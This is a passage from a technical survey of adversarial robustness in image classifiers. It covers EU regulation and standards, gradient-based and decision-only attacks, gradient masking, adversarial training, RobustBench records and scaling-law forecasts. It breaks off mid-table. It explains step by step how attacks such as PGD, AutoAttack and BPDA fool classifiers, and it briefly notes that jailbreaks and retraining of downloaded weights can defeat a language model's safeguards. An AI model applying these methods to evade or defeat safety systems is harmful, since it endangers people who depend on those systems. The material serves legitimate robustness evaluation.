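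The article sets separate requirements for robustness, which covers errors and faults, and cybersecurity, which covers attackers. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) argues that adversarial robustness belongs to both. On this reading, a provider can't leave adversarial examples to its security department alone, because they also show how the system behaves on the worst inputs it could receive.

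The Act gives no figure for "appropriate". A provider must take into account the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and must state in the instructions for use the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which it tested the system. Customers can therefore see the levels, but the provider chooses them and the tests used.

The article refers to the state of the art, but its wording does not settle how this applies to adversarial robustness. If the best available networks still fail on many altered inputs, a provider might argue that a similar failure rate is appropriate. A regulator could reply that the system is then unsuitable for any use in which such a failure would injure someone.

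Harmonised standards are supposed to make the duty more concrete. A provider that follows a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC has been drafting prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. It also collaborated on part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, so European and international work on the subject overlaps.

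The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards fell behind schedule. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own safety legislation. However, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation. Article 15 will therefore affect a network that reads road signs only indirectly, through vehicle regulations that may word the requirement differently.

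### Deliberate misuse of general-purpose models

For large language models, the main hostile input is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model help with something its safeguards should block, such as making a weapon. Attackers can write whatever they like, so there is no natural ε. A requirement can instead limit how often attacks succeed, or set a minimum for the skill and time a successful attack requires.

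The safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is for providers of the most capable models. Those that sign it commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and harmful retraining. What counts as sufficient depends partly on how the provider releases the model. This makes sense because an attacker who can download the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, while a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for attacks and block accounts. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet their obligations under the EU AI Act.

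The developers' own frameworks mostly call for an argument that risk has been reduced enough. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" capability can be released only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Evidence can include how much effort expert testers need to get past the safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level, and company reviewers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

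Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to require the company to show that its safeguards were robust to persistent attempts at the most serious misuse. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

In each case the company writes the requirement, can change it, gathers most of the evidence and decides whether that evidence is good enough. Under any of these documents, a company could adopt a numerical limit, for example that a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests must take expert testers at least 100 hours to find. Outsiders could check such a limit more easily, but the result would depend heavily on who the testers were and what tools they had.

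### Numbers, arguments and judgement

Numerical thresholds do occur in these requirements, but the developer or applicant has to supply them. The table gives the position in October 2026.

| Document | Who has to show compliance | Kind of demand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Developers who adopt it | Assess and argue, over a domain the developer defines | Published 2023, current |
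| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Developers who adopt it | Numerical threshold, which the developer sets and justifies | Draft, voting closed in April 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Vehicle makers and suppliers who adopt it | Assess and argue, with targets from the vehicle's safety analysis | Published 2024, marked for revision |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nobody | Guidance only | Published 2024, TS 22440 planned as successor |
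| EASA concept paper | Applicants for approval | Assess and argue, with some bounds the applicant calculates | Guidance, with rulemaking begun |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | "Appropriate" level | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Providers that sign it | "Sufficiently robust" safeguards | Published 2025 |
| Developers' frameworks | The company itself | Assess and argue | Voluntary, each company can revise its own |

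### The case for and against a fixed number

The best reason to fix a number is that outsiders could check whether a developer meets it. For example, a rule might require 60% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ on a named test set. Anyone with access to the network could then attack it, and if it misclassified more than 40% of the attacked images, the developer would have broken the rule. If the rule required only an "appropriate" level of robustness, the same result would not settle whether the developer had complied. A fixed number would also stop developers from choosing a threshold that their network already meets.

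A safety threshold can be useful even if its derivation was rough, as with the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which engineers have designed to for decades. But that figure refers directly to aircraft accidents. Robust accuracy at 8/255 measures performance under small changes in pixel values, and its connection with accidents varies between systems. A requirement of 60% robust accuracy could be needlessly strict for software that sorts holiday photographs and far too lenient for a car with no other way to detect pedestrians.

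Siedel and colleagues object to testing at a single ε because the result discards information. They compare a classifier that withstands every change just below the budget with one that withstands almost nothing. If attacks at the full budget fool both classifiers on every image, both have a robust accuracy of 0%, although the first is much harder to fool. A single ε is also a problem for regulators, because developers who know that the test uses 8/255 may train for exactly that value, and a network that passes could still fail at 9/255.

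Their alternative is the adversarial distance, the size of the smallest change that alters the network's prediction for an input x:

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ such that f(x + r) ≠ f(x).

The average of this distance over a test set distinguishes the two classifiers, but the distance is hard to compute exactly. Any successful attack gives an upper limit on it, and a proof would give a lower limit. Siedel and colleagues estimated the lower limit with a sampling method that carries no guarantee, and the results fell short of their expectations.

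An average distance can also mislead, because it hides the images that are easiest to attack, which usually matter most for safety. Suppose one network's predictions all change at a distance of 8/255, while another's change at 1/255 for half the images and at 15/255 for the rest. Both have an average of 8/255, but an attacker limited to 4/255 can change none of the first network's predictions and half of the second's.

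Reporting robust accuracy at several perturbation budgets avoids both problems because it shows how many images fail at each budget. A rule could set a minimum accuracy for several budgets, but it would still cover only the changes that its chosen norm describes.

Another problem with a rule based on attacks is that a better attack can turn a pass into a fail even though the network has not changed. Regulators could treat this as they treat a newly discovered software vulnerability and require a new assessment. They could instead set the minimum for certified robust accuracy, which a new attack cannot lower as long as the proof is correct. However, a network would then fail if nobody could prove its robustness, even if it were robust.

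A general standard is better suited to specifying how developers test than what score they must reach. It could require adaptive attacks, results at several attack budgets, and a pass threshold set before testing. Rules for a specific product could also set a minimum score, because in that case the regulator knows what an attacker can physically change and what happens when the network is wrong.

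## Attack experiments and the accuracy that survives them

Projected gradient descent, one of the attacks that the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 accepts, can make a network look far more robust than it is. In 2020, Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Under an improved version of that attack, with ℓ∞ perturbations limited to just under 8/255, its accuracy fell only to 79.67%. When they added three other attacks, it fell to 40.22%.

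### Following the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers use a loss function and its gradient, as training does. The loss L is high when the network assigns the correct class y a low probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for every pixel value, how quickly the loss would change if that value increased slightly.

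The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014, uses only the sign of each entry in this list:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

The attack computes the gradient once, then moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction the gradient indicates will raise the loss. It finds the worst permitted change against a linear classifier, but a deep network's gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the network's behaviour 8/255 away.

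Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓL(f(x⁽ᵏ⁾), y)) ).

Here η is the step size and P is a projection that moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 out of 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. Four upward steps take the value to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so P returns it to 108. If the gradient changes sign, the next step lowers the value. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting points within the budget, because a single search can get stuck where every small step lowers the loss even though a larger loss exists elsewhere.

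PGD became the most popular white-box attack because it takes little compute and usually works well. Croce and Hein found that its result depends heavily on the step size, and that the loss often stops rising after a few steps. A report that a network "withstood 1,000 steps of PGD" is therefore weak evidence that the network was attacked thoroughly.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Each attack runs only on the images the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds.

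The first is Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with large steps of 2ε to explore the permitted range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss found has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

This attack uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The gradient of this loss can round to zero when the network's scores are far apart. For example, if a two-class classifier scores an image 5 for the correct class and 3 for the wrong one, the correct class has a probability of 88%. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by 100 doesn't change any prediction, but it reduces the wrong class's probability for this image to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to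 zero. The gradient then becomes exactly zero too, so the attack has no direction to follow. This happened to the network with the 79.67% score. When Croce and Hein divided its scores by a constant, ordinary PGD succeeded on far more images, although the division changed none of the network's decisions.

The second attack is Auto-PGD with a loss designed to avoid this problem, the difference of logits ratio:

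DLR = −(z_y − z_rival) / (z₁ − z₃).

The loss divides the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class by the gap between the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 therefore leaves it unchanged. AutoAttack aims a variant of this loss at one wrong class at a time, which takes nine runs on CIFAR-10. On one network, this targeting lowered the surviving accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

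FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, then checks whether that change is within the budget. At each step, it approximates the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image and moves the image towards that boundary.

The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, only the scores the network returns for up to 5,000 queries per image. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. It is much weaker than the gradient attacks on most CIFAR-10 networks, but it still works when a network's gradients are useless.

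AutoAttack's four attacks are far more reliable together than any one of them alone. Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks without random components, on four sets of images. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, and came within 0.03 points of the reported figure for the other. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

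### When the attacker sees only the decision

A company that offers a classifier as an online service may return only the predicted class, without scores. An attacker can then tell whether an altered image fools the network, but not whether a failed attempt came close.

RayS, an attack by Chen and Gu, works under this restriction. It picks a direction in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, then uses binary search to find how far it must move before the prediction changes. It then reverses the direction for one block of pixel values at a time, starting with large blocks and moving to smaller ones, and keeps each reversal that shortens this distance. The attack succeeds if the final distance is within ε.

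Hiding the scores makes attacks slower and less effective without removing the adversarial examples. It also makes measurements of robustness less accurate. Croce and colleagues found that a leaderboard based on RayS, a decision-only attack, tended to overestimate robust accuracy, even compared with the figures in the defences' own papers. An attacker who steals or copies the network would no longer face the restriction, so a decision-only test is a poor basis for a worst-case claim.

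### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial examples that exist nearby. In the two-class example, the inflated scores cause it as a side effect of the arithmetic. The design of many proposed defences has also caused it, usually without their inventors noticing.

A defence might round each pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD leaves the input unchanged. An attacker who knows about the rounding can keep it when computing the network's output but ignore it when computing the gradient. The resulting direction is approximate but usually good enough for the attack to work. Researchers call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

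If a randomised defence adds fresh noise to each image, the gradient changes every time, so a single gradient is of little use to an attacker. The attacker can instead average many gradients at the same point. When Croce and Hein averaged 20 at each step, the robust accuracy of one randomised defence fell from the reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

Both remedies are adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. They are necessary because a fixed set of attacks can only test for kinds of failure its designers had already seen. A developer who builds a defence against the four attacks in AutoAttack may produce one that stops only those four.

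A fixed set of attacks can greatly overestimate robustness, as it did for a defence called k-winners-take-all. The defence's paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. Among AutoAttack's individual attacks, the stronger of the two Auto-PGD versions left 32.34%, Square Attack left 20.44%, and FAB failed on every image. Croce and colleagues treated the success of Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, as a warning sign. They ran it with 30 restarts instead of one, which lowered robust accuracy to 7.40%. On another network with the same defence, an adaptive attack lowered it to 0.16%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack reduces the robust accuracy left by the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 percentage points.

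No rule determines when an adaptive attack is good enough. Croce and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and others, who used new adaptive attacks to break many defences whose inventors had already tried to attack them adaptively. A regulator who requires "an adaptive attack" would still have to ask who designed it, how long they spent on it, and whether they wanted it to succeed.

### Training on attacked images

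Adversarial training is one of the few defences that has held up under years of such testing. Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). If θ stands for the network's weights, training aims for

min over θ of the average over training examples (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the most damaging permitted change to each training image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. In practice, the developer runs perhaps ten steps of PGD on a batch, updates the weights once, and repeats the process on the next batch with the updated network. Each update then takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

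If PGD could solve the inner problem exactly, a low training loss would at least guarantee robustness on the training images. PGD only finds some change δ′, for which

L(f_θ(x + δ′), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y).

Training therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The true maximum can stay high at a point the attack never visits, and even an exact solution would cover only the training images and the chosen norm.

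This gap between the loss found and the true maximum sometimes widens suddenly. To save time, developers may replace the ten steps with one or two. The network can then learn to resist that short attack while losing its robustness to longer ones, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that avoided this failure in only half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs on CIFAR-10 avoided it and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Only a multi-step method that required several times as much computation did better in the comparison. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), another fast method scores 40.23% at 8/255, 28.04% at 12/255 and 0.00% at 16/255.

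Multi-step training has a milder problem. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the developer first lowers the learning rate, then falls as training continues. Developers often use the version of the network saved near the peak, which they have to find by attacking images held back from training.

### The RobustBench record

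RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is on record. It assumes a white-box attacker, and its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the developers' figures. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network. The maintainers exclude three kinds of defence that AutoAttack cannot measure reliably: networks whose gradients are mostly zero, networks with random components, and networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues exclude them because, without a proof of robustness, such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the network more robust. The ranking therefore omits any network of these kinds, even if it is robust.

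At 8/255 in ℓ∞, the best entries for CIFAR-10 have developed as follows:

| Year | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Original adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | With extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Revised architecture, 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
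| 2024 | Larger network, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points in the two years to 2020, then by about 8 points over the next four. Much of the improvement came from more training data. The 2020 network reached 65.87%, while the same architecture trained without extra photographs reached 57.14%. The 2024 network came from a study of how robustness grows with computing power, which also predicted a ceiling.

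For networks trained this way, the upper bounds are probably close to the true worst-case accuracy. Many people have attacked the 2018 network, and when Croce and colleagues looked at its developers' leaderboard of attacks, the best attack led the second best by only 0.03 points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* introduces an attack called BETA, which matched AutoAttack on several adversarially trained networks. Even so, different attacks may all miss the same adversarial examples.

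The 2024 network misclassifies 632 of 10,000 unaltered test images, and attacks make it misclassify another 1,997. IEC 61508's lowest level, SIL 1, allows an on-demand safety function to fail dangerously on at most one demand in ten. If an attacker altered every image while staying within the budget, and every error were dangerous, this network would fail on more than one in four.

The 2024 network was still first in an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, but few newer networks have been submitted, so its rank doesn't show that progress has stopped. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the most recent entry on RobustBench dates from 2024.

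At least one later paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), reports a higher score of 74.97% under AutoAttack, about 1.3 points above the record, with 95.76% clean accuracy. Their network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. They compared it only with the 71.07% network, and the April 2026 leaderboard does not include it, so the figure lacks RobustBench's independent check. They also compared training settings by test accuracy, which tends to inflate the final score slightly. However, the network is an ordinary deterministic transformer with no obvious source of gradient masking, so AutoAttack should measure its robustness reasonably well.

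In their experiments, a smaller transformer trained only on CIFAR-10's own images had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Adding nine synthetic images for every real one raised these figures to 94.40% and 73.77%.

### Scores that later fell

Several entries on RobustBench have two robust accuracies, one from AutoAttack and a lower one from an attack that someone designed later. Three of them started from a network already on the list and added a component meant to make it more robust. MeanSparse, the component in two of these cases, suppresses small variations in a network's internal values around their average. The other added a block based on differential equations, known as a neural ODE. The scores of the original networks give a useful comparison:

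| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on the 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every case, the addition appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but a better attack reduced the new network's accuracy below the original's. For MeanSparse, the better attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA, a method for getting past flat components. For the neural ODE, the evaluators used an even simpler attack: they generated adversarial images on the original network, whose gradients were intact, and tested the new network on them.

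The original networks' scores are also upper bounds, so a future attack could lower them too. But the burden of proof should fall on the developer of the more complicated network. If adding a component raises the AutoAttack score, either the network has become more robust or the component has made the attack less effective. In these three cases, the second explanation was right.

The robust accuracy of older defences fell much further. One had a clean accuracy of 89.16% and a reported robust accuracy of 32.32%, which AutoAttack reduced to 0.28%. AutoAttack reduced another's from 15.5% to 0.26%. The leaderboard also includes ClusTR, from 2020, which classifies 91.03% of unaltered images correctly and none of them under attack. Its developers had effectively trained a standard network. At the time, a safety case could have relied on any of these papers, and a reviewer who checked only whether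 the developers had run an attack would have accepted it.

For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, RobustBench uses a smaller budget, 4/255 in ℓ∞. The best network in Bunzel's compilation has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy, compared with 63.4% and 27.6% for a network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 on 1,000 images. But the 62.12% may well be a few points too high, because it is an AutoAttack score for a network with MeanSparse, and AutoAttack overestimated the robust accuracy of networks with MeanSparse by 2.2 and 3.1 points on CIFAR-10.

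### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than the best standard networks do. The size of the drop in accuracy matters to anyone choosing a network, whether or not accuracy and robustness conflict in principle. Papers on robustness rarely report this loss, because they compare each new robust network with earlier robust ones.

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with published figures for standard networks. The first comparison used the best figure on record for each image dataset, and the second used the figure for a standard network of the same architecture.

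| Images and budget | Robust networks | Average gap to the best standard network | Average gap for identical architecture (networks compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 points | 7.9 points (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 points | 4.0 points (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 points | 14.0 points (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points (30) |

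The last column is the fairer measure of how much accuracy robust training loses, since the best standard networks often have better architectures and more training data. That column excludes 94 other networks because Bunzel found no published figure for their exact architectures and used figures for related ones instead.

Even the exact matches are rough, because Bunzel trained no networks and relied on figures from different sources, whose training methods differ. For the architecture that RobustBench uses as its standard CIFAR-10 network, he uses a clean accuracy of 96.0%, while RobustBench measured 94.78%. That difference alone changes the gap by 1.2 points. The averages also include networks from as far back as 2018, which makes the current loss of accuracy look larger than it is. Some figure captions contradict the tables. One gives the clean accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 network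 as below 64%, when most exceed 80%. The tables are more reliable because they agree with RobustBench.

The 2024 record holder's accuracy on unperturbed images is 1.1 points below that of RobustBench's standard network and 5.8 points below the best standard result, 99.50%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of robust training. That would require the accuracy of the same large network trained normally on the same 300 million synthetic images, which nobody appears to have published.

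Losing a few points of accuracy can mean many more errors. At 99.50%, a network misclassifies 50 of the 10,000 test images, and at 93.68% it misclassifies 632, nearly thirteen times as many. A manufacturer whose system is rarely attacked could therefore make it more dangerous overall by switching to the robust network. MixedNUTS recovers part of the lost accuracy by mixing the outputs of a standard and a robust network. It reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench.

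### Robustness in other norms

Training at 8/255 in ℓ∞ prepares a network for many tiny changes, each at most about 3% of a value's range. An attacker may prefer to make a few large changes, which the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) describes better. With an ℓ1 budget of 10, an attacker can switch ten of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image from zero to full brightness.

In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tried to measure this weakness on ten networks from RobustBench. He reports that robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under each network's worst norm than under ℓ∞, and that the networks were consistently least robust under ℓ1.

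The direction of this result is plausible, but the 23.5-point figure deserves little weight. Talluri tested several budgets in each norm without stating which ones produced it, and a larger ℓ1 budget would have given a larger drop. He used only one ℓ1 attack, so the true loss could also be greater at the same budgets. The abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the body of the paper gives that gap as 11.2. Several network names do not match their RobustBench scores. One of the tool's checks for gradient masking flags large gradients, so a defence that flattened its gradients to zero would pass it.

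Talluri also cites a larger study, MultiRobustBench (2023), which tested 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging type and strength for each network, the networks did worse than random guessing. This result also depends on the strongest attacks in the set, since almost any network fails if the attacker can change the image enough.

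If an attacker could plausibly make large changes to a few pixels, a developer who cites the 73.71% figure needs a separate test with its own stated perturbation budget. Attacks that use printed patches or altered road signs need physical tests.

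## Scaling experiments and the predicted ceiling

RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network, with 73.71% robust accuracy, came from a study of how much adversarial training improves with more computing power. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a formula to the results of more than 200 training runs. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computing power developers use. They also found that people misread many of the attacked images that had fooled their best network, so 100% may not be a sensible target.

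### What the experiments varied

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a common type of image classifier, with between 6 million and 316 million weights. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so they used image generators to make synthetic ones. Each run used between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images and showed the network nearly all of them only once. Every run used the same method, adversarial training with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 in ℓ∞.

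The experiments used seven collections of generated images, deliberately varied in quality as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. An FID of 0 would mean that the generated and real images match on this measure. The collections' FIDs ranged from 35.54, for a generator that refined each image in only five steps, to 1.65.

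### The fitted formula

The main formula is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. L is the loss on the test set, which combines the error on unaltered images with a penalty for how much an attack changes the network's output.

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size. Its fitted coefficient, A, is 6.69, and its exponent, α, is 0.24, so using ten times as many weights cuts this term by 42%. The second term is the loss due to limited data. Its exponent, β, is 0.23, so using ten times as many images cuts it by 41%. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and an infinite supply of images of the same quality.

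Image quality affects the last two terms:

E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

If the FID worsens from 1.65 to 6.79, E′ rises from 0.56 to 0.67, so the loss levels off at a higher value. B′ falls from 7.5 to 5.6, which means there is less loss that adding more images can remove. With 100 million images, the total loss is still higher for the collection with the worse FID.

Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results:

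robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

This gives the accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

The record network has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images plus real photographs. Training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. At an FID of 1.65, the three terms of the loss are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which add up to 0.695 and correspond to an accuracy of 73.6%. The third term, the floor E′, makes up four fifths of the loss, so an infinitely large network with unlimited images of this quality would gain only about ten percentage points of accuracy.

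### The plateau and the cost of approaching it

The predicted plateau depends on the quality of the images and on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted an alternative in which poor images limit the benefit of adding more data. Converting each formula's floor to accuracy with the straight line gives:

| Formula | Image quality | Lowest possible loss | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
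| Main | Perfect (FID 0) | 0.48 | 89.8% |
| Alternative | Perfect (FID 0) | 0.52 | 86.8% |
| Main | Existing generator (FID 1.76) | 0.56 | 83.8% |
| Alternative | Existing generator (FID 1.76) | 0.55 | 84.5% |

The plateau near 90% therefore assumes an unlimited supply of perfect synthetic images. With the existing generator, both formulas put it near 84%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with perfect images. That is roughly 700 million times the computation used for the record network, and would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips available at the time. So much is needed because each tenfold increase in computation removes only about 24% of the loss above the floor. With perfect images, the main formula gives an accuracy of about 86% at 10²⁵ operations, 87.4% at 10²⁷ and 88.7% at 10³⁰.

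The 10³⁰ estimate is rough, since lowering the target by 1.3 points would cut the required computation a thousandfold. Human performance, estimated at 90.46%, is also slightly above the formula's plateau, so with the published constants no amount of computation would reach it. The 10³⁰ figure is best read as the computation needed to get within a point or two of human performance.

### Testing the extrapolation

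The formula works well within the range of the experiments. It accurately predicted the loss on two image collections that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It also implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had seen. When they used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network (79 million weights instead of 267 million) on more images, robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

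The runs behind the formula used between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, a span of three orders of magnitude, and the record network used about six times the upper figure. The predicted plateau, around 10³⁰ operations, is another nine orders of magnitude beyond the record network, and the effect of a small error in an exponent grows considerably over that distance.

The shape of the formula matters even more. The formula includes a constant floor, so it predicts a plateau whenever the fitted constant is above the loss that corresponds to 100% accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues also tried a plain power law, which has no floor. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, or about 88% accuracy, while under the main formula the loss can't fall below 0.56 with those images. Nobody has trained a network large enough to tell which curve is right.

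The straight line from loss to accuracy can't hold everywhere either, since it gives an accuracy above 100% for any loss below 0.34. It fitted the observed results closely, but the predicted plateau lies beyond their range.

All the networks were also WideResNets trained the same way, so the ceiling is a forecast for one method. According to the main formula, a WideResNet would need roughly three times the record network's computation to match the 74.97% that Wu, Song and colleagues reported for their vision transformer. That score is well below every predicted ceiling, so it doesn't refute the forecast. But it shows that a better architecture can replace some computation, and such an architecture might also have a different ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress needs better architectures and training algorithms.

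### The human study

A plateau below 100% could come from a weakness in the training method or from some attacked images no longer matching their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of their research group and GPT-4 classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

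On average, people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images they were shown, and GPT-4 correctly classified 44%. If people would also have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this estimate.

A stricter count gives a lower figure. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four participants named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class. For example, one photograph of a horse had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images were too unclear to identify.

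The attack did not cause every human error, because some of the photographs were already hard to recognise. The participants misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. They were three colleagues who knew the dataset and the purpose of the study, which Bartoldson et al. acknowledge is a weak basis for estimating human performance. Bartoldson et al. published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could add to the evidence.

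The close match between the human accuracy of 90.46% and the predicted plateau of 89.8% is less convincing than it looks. The alternative formula puts the plateau at 86.8%, and the human and network figures measure different things. A network's robust accuracy comes from attacks designed against that network. The people saw images designed to fool a network, so their score does not measure human robust accuracy. An attacker who could optimise images against human vision might fool them more often.

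### What a 100% target would require

Robust accuracy assumes that the correct label stays the same under every permitted change. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this is evidently false for some images. If a permitted change turns a picture of a horse into what people see as a dog, the metric counts a network as correct only if it still answers "horse". A requirement of 100% robust accuracy would therefore penalise a network for agreeing with people.

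The study shows that 100% is the wrong definition of perfect performance at this budget. It does not prove that 100% is mathematically impossible, because a network might still detect traces of the original class that people cannot see. A regulator who wanted every image to pass would first have to choose a smaller budget or have people check that the altered images still match their labels.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the test. This raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%. But they looked for invalid images only among those the network had misclassified, so removing them could only raise its score. The attack may also have made some of the 7,371 correctly classified images unrecognisable. And because the attack would produce different images for a different network, the same list of invalid images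 can't be used for every network.

Even with this favourable correction, the network fails on about one valid image in five. Invalid images account for part of the gap between 73.71% and 100%, but people could still recognise most of the images the network got wrong.

### Scaling on larger images

On ImageNet, robust accuracy was still rising at the largest scale tested. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained vision transformers with up to a billion weights on datasets of up to 1.3 billion images. To keep the compute manageable, they trained first on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. The robust accuracies below are for a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 4/255, half the limit used for CIFAR-10.

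| Network | Largest training dataset | Relative computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.28 million images | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
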